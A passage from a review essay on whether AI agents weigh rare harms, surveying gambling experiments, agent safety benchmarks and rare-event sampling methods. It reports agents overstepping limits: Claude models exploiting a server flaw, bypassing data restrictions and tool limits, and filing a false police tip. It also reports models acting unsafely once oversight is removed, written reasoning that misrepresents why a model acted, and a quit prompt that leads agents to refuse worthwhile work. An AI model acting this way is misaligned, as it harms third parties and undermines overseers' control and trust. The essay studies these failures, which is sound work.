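A stated risk gives an agent a description of the probability. Simulated outcomes are closer to experience because the agent can learn the probability only from how often the loss occurs, although it may read all the simulations at once instead of making a decision after each. If models share the human pattern, an agent will give the lost backup too little weight when it reads simulations. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) describes earlier research as finding this pattern in language models, but the experimental results are less consistent than that suggests.

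### A hundred rounds with a rare loss

Horowitz and Plonsky had two inexpensive models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between options A and B for 100 rounds. After each round, they showed the model both options' payoffs. In one version, the earlier rounds were part of the conversation, and in the other, every new prompt also listed all past choices and payoffs.

Two of the four tasks had a rare event, and in both, A always paid 0. In the rare-loss task, B paid 1 with 90% probability and −10 with 10% probability, for an average of −0.1. In the rare-gain task, the signs were reversed and B averaged +0.1. The table shows how often each group chose B, in per cent.

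| | Rare loss (B is worse) | Rare gain (B is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, history listed | 74 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation only | 85 | 14 |
| GPT-4o mini, history listed | 90 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini, conversation only | 82 | 49 |
| People | 71 | 28 |

Both people and models chose as if they gave the rare event too little weight, and in six of the eight comparisons the models were further from the better choice than people were. Temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2 gave nearly the same results, so decoding doesn't seem to be the cause.

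These rates show the direction of the error better than its size. B breaks even when the rare event has a probability of 1 in 11, so treating 10% as 9% is enough to make the wrong choice look right. Even after 100 rounds of the rare-loss task, luck leaves B's average payoff positive 45% of the time. A player with perfect records would therefore often choose B, but the models chose it much more often than that.

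The sequence of choices suggests that the models may underweight rare outcomes because they rely heavily on the most recent result. Right after a rare loss, they mostly avoided the risky option, but one round later they had almost returned to their usual behaviour. A rule that picks whichever option paid more in the last round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices across the four tasks, compared with 67% of people's. In the rare-loss task, that rule picks B 90% of the time however large the loss is, because B pays more in nine rounds out of ten. Listing the full history in the prompt helped only a little.

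The models apparently neglected the rare loss because they reacted to the latest outcome, not because they underestimated how likely the loss was. If the clean-up agent's model reacted the same way to a batch of eleven simulations, the agent would leave the disk alone when the deletion came last and run the script when it came earlier.

Models did much better in another test of learning from experience, the Iowa Gambling Task, where players draw cards from four decks. Each card brings a reward, and some also bring a penalty. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports near-optimal scores for models from several developers. In the standard version, one of the losing decks has a penalty on only one card in ten, but that penalty is larger than the rewards from all ten cards combined. A player who ignored rare losses would keep drawing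 from that deck.

The two results may be compatible. On average, the bad deck loses a quarter of its usual reward per card, while the risky option in the rare-loss task loses only a tenth of its usual reward, so the deck's flaw is easier to notice. The models may also have recognized the Iowa task, which is famous. Even so, the models were more sensitive than people to how often penalties occurred, so they may have partly counted losses instead of adding up their amounts.

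### Stated odds against a list of outcomes

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the two formats without any learning by trial and error. They gave 20 models and 360 people these three choices:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

Each choice also came in a version with losses instead of gains. Some prompts stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The second format is similar to what an agent sees when it reads a batch of simulations.

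The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. Among the leading commercial models, the correlation with a chooser that always picks that option was 0.86 or more for reasoning models and below 0.5 for conversational ones, such as GPT-4.1. The conversational models' answers also depended heavily on which option came first and on whether the amounts were gains or losses.

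All the leading models chose the option with the higher average less often when they got a list of outcomes instead of the odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also got much worse, so reasoning doesn't always prevent this. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between models. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model.

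Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to choosing the higher average, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether the order of the explanation and the choice matters, which seems important because an explanation written after the choice can't improve it.

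None of this shows that the models underweighted rare outcomes. When Ge and colleagues fitted the weighting formula to the choices with stated odds, γ was between 0.80 and 0.89 for six of the seven leading models, close to the human value of 0.79, and 2.17 for GPT-4.1. With lists of outcomes, γ was between 0.72 and 1.00 for all seven. On these estimates, the conversational models became more erratic when they read lists but didn't start to neglect small probabilities.

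I wouldn't rely much on the estimates, because three pairs of gambles can't determine a whole curve. GPT-5.1's value with stated odds was 0.81, outside the 95% interval reported for it (1.14 to 1.22). The smallest probability was also 10%, several times the chance of losing the backup.

Two other studies fitted similar curves. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a weighting parameter for a Qwen model of 1.001 for gains (almost no distortion) and 0.800 for losses. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), one method of steering models towards an emotion made them underweight small and moderate probabilities, so a model's probability weighting may not be fixed.

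### A 0.1% chance of losing $5,000

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used a much smaller probability. They gave models the choice between a sure $5 and a 0.1% chance of $5,000, first as a gain and then as a loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times.

None of the 400 answers followed the human pattern of gambling for the gain and accepting the sure loss. The researchers classed 92% of GPT-4's answers as rational, 28% of Llama's, and none of Claude 3 Opus's or Gemini 1.5 Pro's. They don't break down the rest, but only four combinations of choices are possible. In a similar question, they counted taking the sure option both times as rational. If they did so here, both remaining combinations involve gambling on the loss. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would then have risked losing $5,000 every time, Llama 72% of the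 time and GPT-4 8% of the time.

Those choices may reflect neglect of a rare loss, or a preference for gambling on losses at any probability. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro also preferred a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. In the rare-loss question, the gamble and the sure loss had the same average loss, so neither choice was a financial mistake. A sure loss of $1 would have made a better test, because a model that still gambled would be accepting an average loss five times as large.

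Decoding may have made the answers more uniform than the models' probabilities. Bini and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9. If the choice depended on one token and temperature was applied before top-p, an answer with a probability of 25% or less could never appear. The required format also put the choice before the explanation, so the models chose before writing out any calculation.

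Warning the models about human biases made their answers less rational. On three questions from prospect theory, including this one, the researchers added a summary of the theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes. The models then gave rational answers about 29 percentage points less often than when they were only told to act as rational investors. Yechiam and Tarabeih found a related effect with GPT-4o and a Qwen model. After reading scientific reports on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, the models showed more of it when the report had found more of it in people, even though the reports described it as a bias. A prompt that warns an agent about neglecting rare harms could therefore backfire, though neither study tested this.

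### The story around the numbers

The wording of a task can affect an agent's choice. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models stories in which three options had the same average result. In a sports story, the options were a certain half-point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two. The models took the certain half-point 89% of the time when the game was tied, but took the 25% chance 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind with two minutes left.

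In another story, about changing careers, the models took more risk when they stood to gain. In the three military and trade stories told in English, they almost never took the riskiest option. The stories affected reasoning models about as much as the others. When Payne replaced the stories with symbols, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 rated the options as equal every time.

The sports result is weak evidence of bias. A team that is 15 points behind has a good reason to try the long shot, so the story changed the value of the points as well as their description. Still, the results show that a story can affect which option a model chooses when the numbers don't favor either one. An agent asked to "tidy up old logs" might make a different decision about the same script than one asked to "free space before the server crashes".

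Ge and colleagues found that whether a gamble involved gains or losses made little difference to reasoning models, which seems to contradict Payne. This is probably because one option in each of their pairs had a better average, so the models could choose by calculating the averages. In Payne's stories, the options have equal averages. o3 calculated them correctly in about 85% of its answers to the military stories and then chose on other grounds.

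### Why the results differ

The age of the models probably explains some of the disagreement. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models simple gambles at even odds and recorded how often they accepted one that was worse on average than the alternative. GPT-4o mini, one of the two models in the 100-round experiment, did so 53.6% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.6% for GPT-5.2. A model that accepts bad gambles at even odds will also do badly when it has to work out the odds, whether or not it has a specific problem with rare events.

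Format also matters, even for current models. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, choose between two tools for a recurring job. The models saw a log of each tool's record over at least 180 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. The models then read in the prompt that the better tool had just failed.

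With the log and an irrelevant note in memory, the models switched to the worse tool in only 0.4% of cases. In the 100-round experiment, by contrast, the latest outcome dominated their choices. But when a model first wrote a lesson about the failed run and a fresh session of the same model read it alongside the log, the rate rose to 11.6%. Most of the increase came from cases where the log didn't include the fact that failures were independent, so a model could reasonably infer from a recent failure that the tool had broken. The effect was large for some models, but Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of 10 percentage points or more for the Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 models. Lessons about a lucky success with the worse tool barely raised the rate.

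A log of successes and failures gives a model something close to a stated probability, which could explain why the models used it well. A written lesson instead turns a single outcome into general advice. An agent may therefore decide differently depending on whether it reads "one deletion in 50 runs", all 50 accounts, or a lesson drawn from the latest account.

| Experiment | How the model learns the odds | Smallest probability | Weight given to unlikely outcomes |
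|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Plonsky | payoffs, round by round | 10% | too little, except right after they occur |
| Ge and colleagues | stated odds | 10% | slightly too much, with one exception |
| Ge and colleagues | list of past payoffs | 10% | about right or too much |
| Bini and colleagues | stated odds | 0.1% | unclear, but no human-like overweighting |
| Payne | stated odds in a story | 25% | depends on the story |
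| Nakayashiki | log of successes and failures | 7% | about right, unless the model reads its own lesson |

Only one of these experiments used a probability of a few per cent or less, and it tested models from 2023 and 2024. None of these experiments gave a current model a list of outcomes that included a disaster with a 2% probability, which would be closest to the clean-up agent's situation.

### Listed outcomes and unlisted harms

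In all these experiments, the model gets the possible outcomes from the prompt or from the payoffs it observes. The experiments can therefore show whether a model gives enough weight to a harm it has been shown, but not whether it would think of the harm unprompted. If the decoding or the model's own distribution has kept the deletion out of every simulation, the agent can't weigh that loss when it chooses. A reasoning model that scores perfectly on gambles could still run a script that stops the payroll if nobody has listed that outcome.

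The gambles also state each loss as a number. A simulation might instead end with "the backup folder is empty", and the agent must then judge how bad that is before weighing it against some free disk space.

How a model weights probabilities matters only if the model makes the final choice. If a program averages the scores of the simulations, each simulation counts equally, wherever it appears in the batch. If a model chooses, a moderate distortion may do no harm. At γ = 1.2, the 2% chance counts as 0.9%, which is still above the 0.5% at which running the script stops being worthwhile. At GPT-4.1's γ of 2.17, it would count as about 0.02%, and the agent would run the script even though the prompt stated the risk exactly.

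## Do agents consider unlikely harm before they act?

Unlike a model choosing between gambles, an agent that works with files, bank accounts or web pages usually gets only a request, so it has to think of possible harms itself. An agent that does something harmful may not have thought of the harm, may have thought of it but judged it too unlikely to matter, or may have taken the risk seriously and gone ahead anyway. If the suspicion about decoding is right, agents will often not think of unlikely harms at all.

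### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured how far a model's knowledge of risks carries over to its conduct. They ran several agents on 144 test cases with simulated tools and kept 328 records in which an agent had done something risky. They turned each record into three tests:

- *Knowledge.* The model reads a short summary of the situation and the action, and answers whether the action is risky. In one example, which is close to the clean-up script, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
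- *Identification.* The model answers the same question after reading the full record, including the user's instructions, the agent's commands and the tools' responses.
- *Execution.* The model takes over as the agent just before the risky action and continues the task. Another language model scores the safety of its actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

The table shows the pass rates of nine models, in per cent.

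| Test | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Identification | 78.2 | 60.4 | 88.4 |
| Execution | 13.3 | 4.9 | 25.6 |

More capable models weren't noticeably better at acting on the risks they could identify. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified 88.4% of the risks but avoided only 15.6% of them.

The gap is probably real, but the design exaggerates it. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the first two tests. The researchers also chose situations in which some agent had already acted riskily, which made a low score on the execution test likely. The 13.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often agents act safely in ordinary work.

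The tests also don't show that the harms were unlikely. The safety score combines likelihood and severity in one number, and nobody estimated the probability of each harm. In the disk example, the user hadn't mentioned that some of the files might be important, and the chance of deleting an important file could be quite high.

### A second look by the same model

Tang and colleagues then put a check between the agent and its tools:

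1. The agent proposes an action.
2. An "abstractor" rewrites the situation as a short general description, much like the summaries in the knowledge test.
3. A "verifier" looks for risky steps that the user hasn't confirmed.
4. If it finds one, it returns a criticism and the agent proposes something else.

The same language model plays all of these roles. Across eight models, the check raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14.0% to 69.3%. The researchers report this gain of 55.3 percentage points as a 55.3% reduction in risky actions. Failures fell from 86.0% of the tests to 30.7%, a relative drop of a little under two-thirds.

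The abstractor seems to help by removing detail. In a case about financial records, the verifier alone flagged the range of dates, but with the abstractor it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

Adding safety guidelines to the agent's instructions, without a verifier, raised the average pass rate to 45.3%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 69.2%, not far below the 78.1% with the verifier. The verifier also raised the agents' average helpfulness from 0.72, with no safety measures, to 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 3.

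The models didn't change, so they must have been able to recognize most of these risks already. The most likely explanation is that the agents often didn't consider the risks until something prompted them to. But the verifier also applies a stricter standard by flagging risky steps that the user hasn't confirmed, which would also change the behaviour of an agent that had noticed a risk and accepted it. Tang and colleagues graded only the agents' actions in the execution test, so their results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

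### Changing the circumstances of an action

A more recent test, *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), also grades the agent's written reasoning. It starts from 157 records in which an ordinary request led to an unintended risk. It cuts each record off at an important decision and has a model write the next thought and action. It then changes one circumstance at a time, keeping the user's goal and the tools as similar as possible.

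| Circumstance | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of the harm | a message contains a scheduling error | it contains leaked passwords |
| Scale | one recipient | all employees |
| Who is affected | an adult who knows technology well | a child |
| What depends on it | a personal draft | an email template for the whole company |
| Oversight | someone must confirm the action | it takes effect without review |
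| Reversibility | a deleted file that can be restored | confidential data published online |

The researchers also varied whether the agent could do what the user asked without causing harm. If *F* is the set of actions that fulfil the request and *S* is the set that avoid the risk, a safe path exists when

$$F \cap S \neq \emptyset.$$

An agent asked to free some disk space can avoid deleting the only backup if there are other files to delete. If it is asked to empty the folder that contains the backup, it can't safely do what was asked, so it has to refuse, ask first or suggest something else.

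This made a large difference in all 20 models. The table shows how often they acted unsafely, in per cent, for two of the study's three groups. (The third consists of open models with extra safety training.)

| Models | Safe path available | No safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4–7.4 | 26.8–40.0 |
| Other general-purpose open models | 12.0–21.5 | 57.9–82.6 |

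The agents were fairly good at choosing a safe method when one existed, but much worse at refraining from what the user had asked them to do.

Removing oversight changed behaviour the most. When nobody would review the action, models acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases (52.3%) they had originally handled safely. Increasing the number of people or things affected had this effect in only 14 of 78 cases. In one example, models that had withheld customers' personal data shared it after the user approved the sharing in advance and then became unavailable.

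An agent ought to be more careful when nobody can catch its mistakes, so this looks like a failure to consider risk. The customer example is less clear, because advance approval gives the agent a reason to proceed and an absent user can't answer a question. The agents may have responded to those changes without misjudging the danger.

The probability of harm is not one of the six circumstances. Oversight comes closest, because a review lowers the chance that a mistake takes effect, but Shang and colleagues didn't quantify that chance.

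The grades for the agents' written reasoning help explain the unsafe actions. An agent got the lowest grade if it treated the request as routine and the highest if it described a specific future consequence. Unsafe actions most often followed reasoning that didn't recognize the risk at all. But Llama 3.1 8B still acted unsafely in about half of the cases where it had described the consequence.

At least some agents, then, fail to think of a harm, and some think of it and act anyway. The reasoning grades don't record whether an agent dismissed a harm as improbable. They are also the least reliable part of the study, because the automatic graders agreed with people on only 68% of the reasoning samples, compared with 79% of the judgements about whether an action was safe.

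### The option to quit

An agent might go ahead partly because its instructions don't mention stopping. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit option to quit and tested it with 12 models (counting Qwen 3 32B twice, with and without extended reasoning) on 144 high-stakes scenarios. The scenarios come from ToolEmu, a set of simulated tool-use tasks that Tang and colleagues also used. In one scenario, the user wants to send an entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note.

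A simple prompt allowed the agent to quit at any time. A stricter one required it to quit in certain situations, such as when it needed more information to act safely. The table compares the stricter prompt with the ordinary prompt. Safety and helpfulness are both scored from 0 to 3.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
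| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 25% |

On average, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. With the simple prompt, safety rose by 0.17 and helpfulness hardly changed. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" and that just giving them the option to stop doesn't overcome it.

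The average understates how much helpfulness fell among the models that quit. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average for the six commercial models and by 0.31 for GPT-4o, while most of the open models rarely quit and gained slightly. Many agents also weren't very helpful to begin with. Claude 4 Sonnet could abandon 72% of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness because it had scored only about 1 out of 3 when it attempted all of them. An agent that usually does the job well could lose much more.

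The harms in these scenarios were unmentioned rather than unlikely. The users' requests were innocent but left out important details, and the simulator created situations designed to make the agent more likely to fail.

The stricter prompt doesn't make an agent weigh small probabilities either. One of its conditions for quitting is that the agent "cannot rule out negative consequences" of its possible actions. An agent that followed this literally would refuse to run the clean-up script even if the chance of losing the backup were 0.1%, which is low enough to make running it worthwhile. All 144 scenarios were risky, so the experiment couldn't measure how often agents would quit a job worth doing.

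### Plans that run and still go wrong

Some harmful actions produce no error message. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) looks for these in a simulated kitchen with rules for 77 actions and 262 objects. A model writes a complete plan for a dish, and a program carries it out and tracks the state of everything in the kitchen. If the plan uses a cutting board for raw chicken and then for salad without washing it in between, every step succeeds but the salad is contaminated. Lu and colleagues call this a latent failure.

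Six models each planned 100 dishes. Between 29% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 56% (GPT-5.4) of their plans contained a latent failure, and 20% to 45% contained a failure that no later step could undo. The plans also commonly left the stove on, because they tended to omit the kitchen once the dish was ready.

These hidden failures are not rare in the simulation, where contact with raw meat always contaminates the board and the board always contaminates the salad. In a real kitchen, only some contaminated salads make anyone ill, and the experiment doesn't test whether a model judged the chance of illness correctly. Recipes also seldom mention precautions against contamination, which may be why the models left them out.

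Lu and colleagues reduced the failures with a prompt that told the model to predict how each action would change the kitchen, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. They also tested the prediction and the hazard check separately with GPT-5.4. The table shows the number of failures per plan.

| Prompt | Failures that block a step | Latent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.75 | 1.11 |
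| Predict changes only | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check for hazards only | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Predicting the next state, which is close to simulating an outcome, made no difference to latent failures by itself, whereas checking for hazards, which is closer to stating a risk, halved them. This result comes from only one model in one kitchen, but it suggests that an agent can track the effects of its actions and still miss the danger unless something directs its attention there. The model evidently already had information about many of these hazards, since the prompt added no new facts about the kitchen.

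Feedback didn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 used ReAct, which let it see the result of each step before choosing the next, failures that block a step almost disappeared, but latent failures rose to 1.98 per plan. An agent that waits for an error message will get no warning about the cutting board, or about a clean-up script that deletes the backup and finishes normally.

### A false tip to the police

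Evidence from outside simulations is less detailed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites, some run by American government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to avoid a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic considers their real-world impact minimal.

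According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip that it had seen someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

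Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. This explanation addresses the model's purpose, but not whether it had considered what a false tip might do to an investigation. Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. An agent could persist without thinking of any harm, or after deciding that the task was worth the risk, so this explanation doesn't show whether Claude considered the harm either. Anthropic says its view of the cases may change with further analysis.

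There is little reason to call the harm improbable. Submitting a false tip was itself the problem. It might also have wasted detectives' time, but there is no estimate of how likely that was. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee, and the problem was again the action itself rather than an unlikely side effect. The cases also don't show how often agents behave this way, since a list of incidents leaves out the times when nothing went wrong.

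### High rates of unsafe actions

Benchmarks can't easily test rare harm, because most runs would end without any, so their designers tend to choose situations where harm is likely. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) built *RiOSWorld*, a benchmark of 492 risky computer tasks, such as handling phishing emails. They ran candidate tasks several times, favoured those that often triggered the risk, and made some risks easier to trigger. They also measured separately whether agents intended a risky action and whether they completed it. Most agents intended more risky actions than they completed, so an agent that is bad at carrying out tasks can look safer than it is.

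An agent that fails to avoid a likely harm isn't neglecting a small probability. To test whether it treats small probabilities differently, a researcher would have to vary only the probability of harm. The table does this for the clean-up script, keeping the original gain and loss.

| Chance of losing the backup | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of running the script | +4.0 | −15.1 | −196 |
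| An agent that weighs the risk correctly | runs it | leaves the disk alone | leaves the disk alone |
| An agent that neglects small probabilities | runs it | runs it | leaves the disk alone |
| An agent that never thinks of the backup | runs it | runs it | runs it |
| An agent that refuses any possible harm | leaves the disk alone | leaves the disk alone | leaves the disk alone |

An agent that neglects small probabilities would act like one that never thought of the backup in a test at 2%, and like one that weighs the risk correctly in a test at 20%, so both tests are needed to identify it. None of these experiments varies the probability of harm in this way. Their agents might neglect rare harms, but they also ignored harms that were likely or certain, so rarity can't fully explain why they ignored harm.

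### What the agent's reasoning would show

Even if researchers varied the probability, an agent's choice alone wouldn't show why it ran the script. They would also need the reasoning it generated just before acting, to check whether it mentioned the backup, how likely it considered the loss, and why it went ahead. "The script might match the backup folder, but that's very unlikely" would suggest that the agent misjudged or neglected the probability, while "The user asked for this, so I'll proceed despite the risk" would suggest that it accepted the risk in order to follow the request.

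A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acts, though. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had reached real systems during security exercises. One model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic at first assumed it believed this. Researchers then restarted the model from points in the record and gave it stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief didn't explain its actions well. Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

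Researchers could use the same method on the clean-up agent. They could restart it many times from just before it runs the script, sometimes adding a note that the search pattern might match the backup folder, and sometimes also giving the chance as 2%. If the agent stops after the first note, it probably hadn't thought of the loss. If it stops only when the note includes the figure, it had probably judged the loss too unlikely to matter. If it runs the script in every version, it is either giving a 2% risk too little weight or going ahead regardless of the risk, and a version with a 20% chance would help distinguish these. A note about something irrelevant would show whether any interruption makes the agent more cautious.

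Restarting the agent with different decoding settings would also test whether truncation keeps the risk out of its reasoning. It would suggest so if the agent mentioned the backup in 3% of runs with unmodified sampling and never with top-p at 0.95. Tang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used a temperature of 0, so a model that would have considered the danger in a third of sampled attempts could have never mentioned it in their tests.

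## How can outcomes that ordinary sampling misses be brought into view?

Even with truncation off, the clean-up agent needs 149 simulations for a 95% chance of seeing a loss that has a 2% probability. It would need about 3,000 if the model assigned the loss a probability of only 0.1%. Statisticians have ways of studying rare events that need fewer samples, and several groups have recently applied them to language models. Most of this work measures how often a model itself generates something harmful, rather than predicting what a script will do to a server.

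### What one greedy answer hides

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. Each model generated one greedy answer per request and 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. Another model judged which answers were harmful. The table shows the percentage of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

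| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

With so many tries, even rare mistakes by the judge could matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's answers, but the rate could be higher for the other models.

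These figures measure how often a model produces a certain kind of text, such as a harmful answer that appears once in 5,000 tries. When a model is used as a simulator, its outputs are predictions about events. If it generates "the backup is gone" in some of ten thousand simulations, that frequency estimates the probability the model gives to the loss, which may differ from the real risk.

### Importance sampling

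Direct sampling is an inefficient way to measure a small probability. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the usual rule that *m* samples of an event with small probability *p* yield a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{mp}$. Measuring a 2% risk to within a tenth of its value therefore takes about 5,000 samples.

Importance sampling draws instead from a distribution in which the event is common, and then corrects for having done so. Let *p* be the model's distribution over texts, *q* the distribution used for sampling, and *O* the set of texts that describe the outcome. The estimate from *n* samples is

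$$\hat P(O) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, \mathbb{1}(y_i \in O), \qquad y_i \sim q.$$

Each text that describes the outcome counts for less than one if *q* makes it more likely than *p* does.

Suppose the model gives the deletion a probability of 2%, and a developer alters the simulator so that it reports a deletion half the time. Each report then has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. If 50 of 100 simulations report a deletion, the estimate is 50 × 0.04/100, or 2%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Direct sampling would need 4,900 simulations to match that standard error.

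The hard part is finding a good *q*. Angell and colleagues calculate the difference between the model's average internal activations on safe and unsafe examples. Adding that difference to the activations during generation makes harmful answers more common. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' probabilities at every token, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

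With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest events, because such an event turns up only about once in 10,000 direct samples. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments cover only single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

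The estimates also varied greatly with the wording of a request. The estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. A simulator might be just as sensitive to its prompt, although the real risk to the backup doesn't depend on the wording.

### Why reweighting can't undo truncation

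Importance sampling works only if *q* gives some probability to every text in *O* that the model could generate. Truncation breaks this condition, and the weights cannot correct for a text that is never sampled. If *q* is nucleus sampling at 0.9 in the six-token example, "delete" never occurs, so every term in the sum is zero and the estimate is zero for any *n*.

Low temperature doesn't violate the condition. At 0.5, "delete" occurs in 0.09% of simulations and has a weight of about 22, so the average is right in the long run, but 40% of batches of 1,000 would contain no deletion. A temperature of 2 makes a better *q* here because it raises "delete" to 7%, with a weight of about 0.29, and cuts the number of simulations needed to roughly a quarter. In a long text, however, it would also produce a lot of nonsense.

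An altered simulator that gives a text a probability just above zero can distort estimates almost as much as one that gives it zero. Suppose the model can report the deletion in two ways, each with a probability of 1%, and the altered simulator uses the first wording 49.9% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. About 90% of batches of 100 will miss the second wording, and their estimates will be close to 1%. A batch that includes it once will give about 11%, because that text has a weight of 10. The estimates average to the correct 2% over many batches, but hardly any single batch gives that figure.

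*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. A text's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small mismatches multiply over a long text. The paper's method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty at each token for moving away from the original. The training uses a signal that is correlated with the event, so it needs no examples of the event itself. If the event is the deletion of a database, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command, even though many such commands do no harm.

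Tests of the method covered more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events in GPT-2 with probabilities below one in 10 million, 128 samples after training were typically enough to estimate the true probability to within a factor of about 15 in 95% of runs. However, the events were very simple, such as a certain word appearing within 50 tokens or a word-counting classifier rating the text as profane.

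The training also takes too much computation to be worthwhile for moderately rare events. For one event with a probability of 0.26%, the method needed a twelfth as many samples as direct sampling but about 59 times as much computation, including training. For an event with a probability of about one in a million, it needed 35 times less computation than direct sampling. A one-in-a-million risk would change the decision about the clean-up script only if the loss were above 5 million units. Running a few hundred untruncated simulations is simpler for a 2% risk.

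### Splitting promising texts

Other methods keep the original model and spend more of the effort on texts that are heading towards the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a method called splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If *s* scores how close a text is to the event, and the levels $L_1 < \dots < L_K$ lead up to it, then

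$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}),$$

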